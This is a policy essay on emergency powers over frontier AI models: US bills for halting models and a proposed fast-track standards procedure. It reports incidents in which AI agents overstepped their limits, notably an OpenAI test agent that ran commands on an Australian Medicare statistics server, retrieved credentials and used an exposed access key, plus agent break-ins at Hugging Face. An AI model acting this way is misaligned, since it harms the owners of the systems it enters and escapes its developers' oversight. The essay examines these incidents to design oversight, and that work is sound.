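The main defence of the order is that it was fast. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, waiting for a public rulemaking would have left a tool for cyberattacks available to anyone. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, allows that the decision may have been wise, depending on how serious the flaw was. He objects that the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise with powers that were not designed for frontier AI, which left the company without due process.

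At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he did not like the government "picking the customers".

The need for speed justifies acting on 12 June better than it justifies what happened afterwards. By 30 June the department had had 18 days to work out what made the models safe enough to release, and it could have published those criteria without the technical details. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration was still regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

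### The FRONTIER Act's ordinary rules

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It developed from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they had released eight days before the Anthropic order. Bullock's list of the draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk does not include a power to halt a model, so the sponsors probably added that power after seeing what happened in June.

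The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It sorts developers by size, using revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
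| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of regulations through the ordinary federal procedure of public notice and comment. The first would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the second would govern the licensing of verifiers and the content of their assessments, and the third would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to create new duties.

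The minimum requirements for frameworks are the closest thing in the bill to a general safety standard, and the Under Secretary would have to review them every year. The 180-day deadline is ambitious for an office that does not exist yet. Large developers would also have at least a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so these rules could do little about a danger that appeared in the first few months.

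### When the Secretary could halt a model

For urgent cases, the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its release or its internal use. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to either of these results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
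- more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting a fall in share prices

The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways. The model could give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that goes beyond what is publicly available. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal activity and information that people could easily find elsewhere.

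"Imminent" is the weakest part of the test. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must be present or impending, but the harm need not be. Read literally, the definition could cover a risk that exists today even if the harm would come years later. A court might instead require the harm to be close in time, since that is what "imminent" normally means. OSHA's undefined "grave danger" caused a similar problem, and Congress could avoid it here by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

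These orders can apply to developers of any size, but the model must generally meet a computing threshold of 10²⁶. The Under Secretary may raise this threshold but not lower it, so a model below it that proved dangerous would be out of reach unless it came from a model already under an order. An order covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. Someone unrelated to the developer who had already downloaded an open model would probably not be bound.

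### From provisional order to final order

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger leaves no time to do so.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The provisional order takes effect |
| 4 March | Last day to send a copy to congressional committees |
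| 11 March | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide after the hearing |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 13 July | A final order issued on 14 April lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary cannot issue one provisional order after another on the same facts. Each order must state what would lead to its withdrawal and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. Violations carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

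At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must let the developer see the information behind it. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, so the hearing is not independent. A court cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lasting 18 days, as the June action did, could begin and end before a judge examined the evidence.

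After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. Sending all cases to one court avoids reversals like those that followed OSHA's vaccine rule.

The bill would have improved on the June procedure. Anthropic would have received the basis for the order in a form it could contest, along with the conditions for ending the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The bill would still not require the Secretary to publish criteria in advance or the department to publish methods for judging the risk. If the department had published such methods, it would normally have to apply them before making its finding.

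The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have stopped the June letter, which cited the danger of models reaching foreign military-intelligence users. A future administration could describe its reasons in the same terms and keep using export controls.

### The bill after the November 2026 elections

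LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

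Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. One dispute is about state laws. The July text would stop states from placing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, whereas Trahan's outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

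The outline would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This may answer a request from Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports independent verification of AI. Fathom welcomed the July bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

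Trump's position makes the outcome uncertain. He has resisted anything that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin calculates that an AI bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, while overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees some signs that shutdown powers could attract majorities that large.

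### The 72-hour order in ARI's blueprint

ARI's August blueprint for a federal law also combines ordinary standards with emergency orders. A regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them on a fixed cycle. The plan covers developers that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

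If a danger appeared that the standards did not cover, named senior officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release. They could also order specific safeguards or recall a model from service. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is how soon a court becomes involved.

| | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Imminent catastrophic risk | Present or imminent severe harm |
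| First time limit | 45 days at most | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for an extension |
| Role of the court | Reviews final orders if the developer sues | Must approve any order that is to continue |
| Evidence the court looks for | Enough that the order is not arbitrary or unlawful | Substantial evidence |
| If nobody decides in time | The provisional order lapses | The order lapses after a fixed period, which ARI does not specify |

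Under ARI's plan, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court by 15 June to keep the Anthropic order in force, and present its evidence while people were still arguing about whether the jailbreak was real. The plan's main advantage is this early court review, because a judge could end a mistaken order before customers lost weeks of service.

The 72-hour limit is a weaker safeguard than it appears. An order stays in force while the court considers an extension, and the blueprint does not specify how long the court has to decide. Officials could therefore keep every order in force for that whole period by requesting an extension. Judges would also have to assess technical and possibly secret evidence very quickly. A law based on the blueprint should give the court a deadline of perhaps two or three weeks and access to technical experts who work for neither side.

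ARI also wants each developer's safety framework to state in advance the conditions for stopping development or release. This could make orders less necessary, because the developer would already have agreed when to stop. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI credits the July bill with giving the government a way to halt a model, but objects that developers would still decide whether to release a risky model in the first place.

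### Whether either text allows an urgent general standard

Neither text contains an explicit power to issue an urgent standard for all developers. Each order under the FRONTIER Act must identify a developer and the models it covers. ARI recognises that setting standards may be too slow for some dangers, but its remedy is to halt or change the dangerous activity, and changes to the standards wait until the next cycle.

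Regulations under the FRONTIER Act follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency skip public comment for good cause. The Under Secretary might therefore be able to change the minimum requirements for safety frameworks within weeks. But the best argument for skipping comment would be that a catastrophe was imminent, and the bill allows action on that ground only through emergency orders.

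A court could read that restriction as applying only to measures against individual companies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes emergency orders as the only way to restrict "a frontier model" on this ground, which does not settle the question. Congress could settle it with one sentence stating whether the Under Secretary may issue urgent rules.

The Secretary could also send the same order to several developers. The bill lets a restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place, so the order could forbid each company to offer its model without, for example, a filter that blocks requests for attack software. This would work much like a temporary standard, but the Secretary would need a separate determination for each developer, any of them could demand a hearing, and the orders would not cover a company that released a new model the following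 month.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) comes closer to combining the two instruments. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with rules due 90 days after enactment. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The general rule covers only the ability to stop a system and would not specify how to make one safe.

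Sponsors introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The bill might not have applied to that breach, because it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but the Secretary would still have to find a risk of catastrophic harm.

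### Why the gap matters, and why it may be prudent

The June episode is the clearest case for a general rule as well as an order. Anthropic said other companies' models had the same weakness. If it was right, the order took two models out of service and left attackers free to use the others. Other developers received no instructions on what to check or repair. If Anthropic was wrong and only its own models were dangerous, an order was the right measure.

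The FRONTIER Act would only partly improve the flow of information. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with sensitive details removed, but would not have to publish provisional ones. Other developers might therefore wait more than six weeks for an official account of a flaw that their own models could share. Orders against single companies may also discourage developers from reporting flaws, because a developer that reports one could lose customers to a competitor that has the same flaw and does not report it.

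After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language to the bill on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If a breach exposes a weakness that several companies share, a duty that applies to all of them makes more sense than a separate order to each.

There is also a good case for omitting urgent general standards. A mistaken rule could disrupt every frontier developer at once, whereas a mistaken order disrupts one developer and its customers, and the government can withdraw it in a day. Officials and security researchers disagreed about how serious the problem with Fable 5 was, so an industry-wide rule written that week would have been poorly grounded. Fathom argues more broadly that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, and prefers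 competing verifiers that can update their methods.

An emergency power to write binding rules without public comment could let an administration favour some companies over others, which gives people who distrust the government with AI a further reason for caution. A general rule is also harder to challenge than an accusation about one model. Limiting the power to named models requires officials to state whose conduct is dangerous and why.

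An order alone is easiest to justify in the first days, when nobody knows how many models have the problem or how to fix it. It is much harder to justify once investigators have found the same flaw in several companies' models and tested a repair, because continuing with separate orders would then needlessly leave some users exposed.

Both texts also fail to link orders to standards. The FRONTIER Act does not require anyone to start writing a standard while a provisional order is in force, whereas OSHA's and ANSI's emergency routes both lead into the ordinary procedure. An order could therefore last more than four months and lapse without anyone considering whether other developers needed a rule. The bill could require the Under Secretary to decide this within 30 days of each provisional order and publish the reasons.

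## An emergency procedure for AI safety standards, worked through

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Almost five months later, the government announced plans to introduce a law in 2027. An emergency standard could have filled part of the gap if a standards body had been ready to write one and companies had had a reason to follow it.

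This procedure is the author's illustration, and no standards body has adopted it. It assumes a 12-member committee at an accredited American standards developer, such as INCITS, working from drafts that a government AI institute supplies.

### The Medicare breach and Australia's response

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. In *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, Gibson (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model had trouble finding the figure and took unauthorised actions. It tried to get non-public data from another health agency and failed. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server through the public reporting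 page, without an account or password. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

Most of the following dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal before dawn, Australian time (18 June in California) |
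| July | After its models break into Hugging Face, OpenAI starts reviewing earlier training and test runs |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach |
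| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review and announces the planned law |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover it and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took the last 14. Detection was the slowest part, and a faster way of writing standards would not have shortened it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the intrusion.

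Early accounts of the breach were partly wrong. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But the late September statement quoted by Gibson lists credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, first described the agents' contacts with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system. Anyone running an emergency procedure would have to base decisions on reports like these and correct those decisions later.

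The planned law would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, accept independent evaluation, report incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not yet defined "incident" or "rapidly", or said which companies count as frontier developers.

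A law with penalties can reasonably take until 2027, but the developers' duty to tell their victims was simple enough to write down much sooner. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a reporting law, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion.

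### Incident reports as a source of triggers

A standards body cannot respond to a hazard it has not heard about. California already has a reporting law for frontier developers, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), but the Medicare breach seems to fall outside it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
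- a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does, results in actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in Australia, and OpenAI has not reported that the model deceived its staff. California's AI safety law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this gap a mistake.

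California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If the law had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But that report would have gone to California, and SB 53 contains no general duty to tell the organisation whose computers an agent has entered.

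A standards committee would not automatically hear about these reports. The office can pass them to the federal government but not to a private committee, and it will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The summaries might reveal a pattern but would come too late to trigger an emergency rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats how to sort incident reports as one of California's main early decisions. The office could help by immediately sending the federal testing centre, CAISI, any report of a hazard that other developers may also face.

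OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This would bring incidents like the Medicare breach much closer to the law's scope. But Services Australia would not learn from monitoring alone that its server was open to attack, so the amendment would also need a duty to notify.

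Other reporting arrangements have similar gaps. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that neither category easily fits the incident, in which OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

OpenAI published its own framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour on 16 September, six days after its email to Australia. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that may require telling an outside organisation, have no fixed deadline, so cases with outside victims are the most likely to wait. OpenAI acknowledged that the industry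 had no explicit disclosure standard and said it wanted to develop better criteria with standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### The procedure step by step

1. **Report.** A developer tells the affected organisation as soon as it discovers an incident and sends a short report to a designated government institute within 72 hours. It can correct the report later. Victims, researchers and other governments can also report.
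2. **Trigger.** Three people with no financial ties to a frontier developer decide within 48 hours whether the case qualifies, and publish their reasons without details that would help an attacker.
3. **Drafting.** Four to six writers have up to ten days to adapt an existing text, with a reason for each requirement.
4. **Ballot and comment.** The committee votes over 14 days. The public can comment during the first ten.
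5. **Reconsideration.** Members receive all the comments and have seven days to change their votes.
6. **Force.** Contracts, audits, developers' own safety frameworks or a law make the rule binding on particular companies.
7. **Expiry and return.** The ordinary consensus procedure starts within 45 days. The rule lapses after 12 months unless a draft of the permanent standard has reached public comment, and after two years in any case.

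The ballot, the week for changing votes, the 45 days and the two-year limit come from ANSI's rules for provisional standards. The public comment is an addition, and it takes no extra time because it runs during the ballot. A member who has already voted yes can still react if an outsider finds a mistake.

A case must meet four conditions to trigger the procedure. An incident or repeatable test must show that the hazard exists. The hazard must probably be present in models from more than one developer. The chance of serious harm before an ordinary standard is ready must be high enough to make waiting unreasonable. Finally, a known measure must reduce the danger, and an outsider must be able to check whether a company has taken it. A committee using ANSI's annex would also have to meet the annex's own conditions.

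The Medicare breach clearly meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because Anthropic's models had done similar things and, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports, Google's Gemini had broken into several systems by guessing login details. If only OpenAI's models had behaved this way, an emergency order against OpenAI would have been more appropriate than a general standard.

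Serious harm is the condition in doubt. Albanese called the direct effects minor, and a panel that looked at this breach alone could reasonably have refused to act. But the same behaviour would be much more dangerous in a hospital's computers, and by September several companies had reported incidents. This evidence is probably enough to justify a rule that is easy to comply with and to reverse, such as a duty to notify victims, though it would not justify stopping all training of agents.

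Notification and limits on internet access both meet the last condition, because an inspector can check either without predicting what a model will do.

Developers may hesitate to report anything if the report could be used to prosecute them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The review also recommended exploring "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use a voluntary disclosure against the company that made it. The November announcement of the planned law did not promise these protections. A sensible compromise would be to protect prompt, honest reports, punish late or false ones, and let investigators use any evidence they find independently. A standards body could not include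 this protection in its own rules, because only a legislature can offer it.

### Days to a rule

The steps take 36 days from discovery to a finished rule, including 21 days for ANSI's minimum voting periods. The following table applies them to two possible starting points. One assumes OpenAI followed the 72-hour rule after recording the breach on 12 August. The other treats Services Australia's confirmation of the vulnerability on 15 September as the report.

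| Step | Time allowed | From OpenAI's record | From the agency's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 3 days | 15 August | 15 September |
| Trigger decision | 2 days | 17 August | 17 September |
| Draft ready | 10 days | 27 August | 27 September |
| Ballot closes | 14 days | 10 September | 11 October |
| Votes final | 7 days | 17 September | 18 October |
| Latest start of ordinary procedure | 45 days | 1 November | 2 December |

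With the earlier start, the committee would have closed its ballot on the day OpenAI sent its email. The rule would have been ready a week before the public heard about the breach and 54 days before the government announced its plan. The later start would still have produced a rule 23 days before the announcement.

Neither rule could have prevented the June breach or sped up OpenAI's notification. To speed up the notification, the committee would have needed to act on the Hugging Face break-in. If the trigger panel had received that case on 31 July and the institute had already drafted a notification rule, the committee could have skipped the ten days of drafting and finished on 23 August. If the rule also covered incidents that developers already knew about, OpenAI's report on the Medicare breach would have been due by 26 August, 15 days before OpenAI sent its email. The agency could then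 have started repairing the server about two weeks sooner.

That gain is modest, and it depends on having a prepared text and on OpenAI being bound by the rule. But it shows the main advantage of a general standard over an order. An order about Hugging Face would have dealt with the incident OpenAI had disclosed, while a general notification rule could also have revealed the one it had not disclosed.

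The calendar is short compared with the time between model releases. Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June 2026 to Mythos 5.1 by September, and in early December the security company Gray Swan published test results for Fable 5.2 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. This suggests a new version about every three months, though the model names are only a rough guide and other companies release models in between. A rule that takes 36 days to make could be ready before the next version. NIST's laboratory needs at least four and a half months, which would span one or two versions, and ISO allows 36 months, which would span about 12.

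But 36 days is too long for a danger that testers find just before a release. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, so a model could reach the public before the committee's votes were final. If the committee had already prepared a text, it would need only 23 days from the report. Otherwise, the government would have to delay the release by an emergency order or persuade the developer to wait.

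### The vote on a 12-member committee

On a committee of 12, a two-thirds vote requires eight members and a three-quarters vote requires nine. The table shows what happens if every developer votes against a rule and everyone else votes for it.

| Developers' seats | Votes in favour | Two-thirds threshold | Three-quarters threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 8 | Passes | Fails |
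| 5 | 7 | Fails | Fails |

If a committee has *n* seats and a rule needs approval from a fraction *t* of its members, developers can block the rule when they hold more than *n*(1 − *t*) seats. On a 12-member committee, they need at least five seats to block a rule under a two-thirds threshold and at least four under a three-quarters threshold.

ANSI's usual one-third limit would allow developers four seats here. If all four opposed a rule, it would pass only if all eight other members supported it. Abstentions do not count, so developers could block the rule by persuading just one of those eight that the question is too uncertain to vote on. The rule would then get seven votes out of 11, or 64 per cent.

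It would be better to give developers three seats and keep the two-thirds threshold. The other nine seats could go equally to organisations that use AI, to government and testing laboratories, and to academics and civil society. If all three developers voted no, the rule would still pass by six votes to three if three of the other members abstained, or by eight to four if one of them voted no and nobody abstained. That margin matters because some of the nine may have ties to a developer.

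ANSI's annex sets no minimum number of voters, so the committee should require at least seven members to vote. Three developers could not prevent a valid vote by staying away. They also could not block the rule by calling it non-urgent, because the outside panel would already have decided whether it was urgent.

Developers could fairly object that the committee might ignore the people who understand the models best. Their engineers should be able to advise the writers, and members who vote no should give reasons that all members read before votes become final. NERC's board treated power companies similarly in its cold-weather decision. A mistaken rule could still pass despite three correct objections, but the expiry date would limit how long it lasted.

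### Who would have to comply

SB 53 offers a practical way to make a provisional standard binding on some developers. It requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how it incorporates national standards and industry best practices. The developer must comply with that framework or face civil penalties. A company could promise in its framework to follow provisional standards from a named committee, and breaking that promise would violate California law. SB 53 does not require the promise, but federal buyers could ask for it in their contracts.

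California can also accept federal guidance in place of its own incident-reporting rules if the guidance is at least as strict. CAISSI could therefore publish the same notification text as guidance. If California designated it, any developer that chose to report under the guidance would be legally required to follow it. This arrangement would not cover rules on other subjects, such as agents' internet access.

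Australia's planned duty to respond to updated standards could provide a stronger link. Parliament might rightly be reluctant to let a private American committee write rules that automatically bind companies in Australia. The law could instead give the new regulator a few days to adopt or reject each provisional standard and publish its reasons. The regulator would then be responsible for the decision without having to write the technical text.

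### Sorting rules by readiness

The committee should begin with rules that inspectors can check using existing methods. The following candidates are in rough order of readiness.

| Candidate rule | How an outsider could check it | Likely effect in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Tell victims immediately and the institute within 72 hours | Compare the developer's records with the dates of its messages | Notification up to 26 days sooner |
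| Use archived web pages, not the live internet, in training and testing | Try to contact an outside server from inside the test environment | Would probably have prevented the breach |
| Let agents use only credentials that their operator gave them | Search activity logs for other keys and passwords | Would have ruled out using the exposed Victorian key |
| Raise an alarm when an agent tries to get around a refusal | Plant restricted pages and count missed alarms | Could have revealed the breach in June |
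| Cap the chance that a model will attempt a break-in | No agreed method | Unknown |
| Cap a model's general capability | No agreed measure of danger | Unknown |

A notification requirement is ready to go into a standard now. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing that the company would in future contact affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI had alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours the week before, so a 72-hour limit is practical, at least for a large company. The standard would also need to specify where to send warnings. OpenAI sent a warning to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, so each country should have a contact point staffed at all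 hours.

Limits on internet access are almost as easy to write. OpenAI has already added network restrictions and controls to block live access. Requiring them of every developer would make some training less realistic, because models learning to find public information, as OpenAI's was, would have to practise on archived web pages. A committee might want to allow live access to approved websites. That would not have prevented this attack if the Medicare portal had been approved, because the agent attacked it through its public reporting page. The provisional rule should therefore require archived pages unless a website's owner has agreed to the testing.

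The rule on credentials would not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because the agent needed no password. It would still help against other incidents, such as the one in which Gemini guessed login details. One rule is unlikely to cover every way an agent could gain access, but the committee could adopt two or three simple rules together.

A standard for alarms would require a few more decisions. A testing laboratory could build a website that refuses a request for information, instruct an agent to find that information, and check whether the developer's monitoring catches an attempt to get past the refusal. Laboratories would have to agree on the tasks and on how many attempts the monitoring may miss. They could start by requiring developers to run the test and report the results, then set a limit after comparing them.

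### Perplexity and the problem of an agreed measure

A cap on general capability would be much harder to write in an emergency, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in late 2026. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

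Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), where *n* = *N*

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity.

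Two companies can get misleading results from this formula if their models divide text differently. Suppose model A splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8. Each token takes three bits, so the passage takes 750. Model B splits the same passage into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 12, or about 3.58 bits per token, so the passage takes about 717 bits. Model B looks worse by perplexity but predicts the passage better. Companies could solve this by measuring bits per character on the same text, which they would have to keep secret so that nobody could train a model on it.

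On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at finding weaknesses in a server, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

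OpenAI's idea still has some merit for a long-term agreement on the pace of development. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and Anthropic published its own results within four days of the proposal. Companies might also combine perplexity with other measures to make gaming harder.

An emergency standard, though, needs evidence that models on the wrong side of its limit are more likely to cause harm, as well as a number that companies can calculate quickly. Without that evidence, a committee could spend its ten days of drafting arguing about the measure and then restrict the wrong models. The model in Australia was dangerous because it had live internet access and kept going after a website refused its request. An inspector would have learned little about either problem from its score at predicting text.

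### Objections

An inspector can check the simplest rules by reading a date or testing a network connection, without measuring a model's intelligence. These rules therefore avoid a problem critics could raise, that AI measurement is too immature for standards of any kind. The problem remains for rules on capability or on help with biological weapons. A trigger panel should refuse to start a provisional standard on these subjects until there is a usable test, even if the danger is serious. The government may then need to restrict a particular model by order while researchers develop a test.

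The shortage of independent experts is harder to overcome. The nine non-developer members, three panel members and perhaps three outside writers make 15 people who must be available at short notice. The Australian Computer Society has asked who will test models and investigate incidents under the government's plan, and how anyone will know they are competent. Ziosi says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. It is also hard to keep experts independent. One of the contributors has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

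For rules on internet access and credentials, the committee could recruit from the much larger field of ordinary computer security. It could also share experts with other countries' institutes and require everyone to disclose recent payments and job negotiations. The procedure can therefore work on some subjects despite the shortage of experts. On biological risks, however, the few people who understand both the biology and the models may be needed as writers, voters and testers at once, and these roles would no longer be separate.

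The procedure also cannot control dangerous models that developers have already released as open weights. People can run their own copies without telling anyone, and a new standard will not change those copies. It could bind cloud companies that host the models or businesses that use them, which would reduce some accidental harm, but it would do little against a criminal with a private server. A developer can add safeguards to its next release, but only a rule in force before the weights were published could have affected the first one. The Medicare breach did not raise this difficulty, because OpenAI had kept the model to itself.

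The rule would only partly cover developers outside the system. Chinese companies face the same hazard, and Moonshot AI has also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express. If Australia makes compliance a condition of operating there, its regulator could apply a provisional standard to any foreign company that wants Australian customers. It could not apply the standard this way to a company that does no business in Australia, even though that company's agents could still reach Australian websites during training.

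Governments can protect themselves against those agents only by securing their own systems. The Medicare portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to the government's better-protected site. That work would have been just as necessary even if every developer in the United States had followed an emergency standard.
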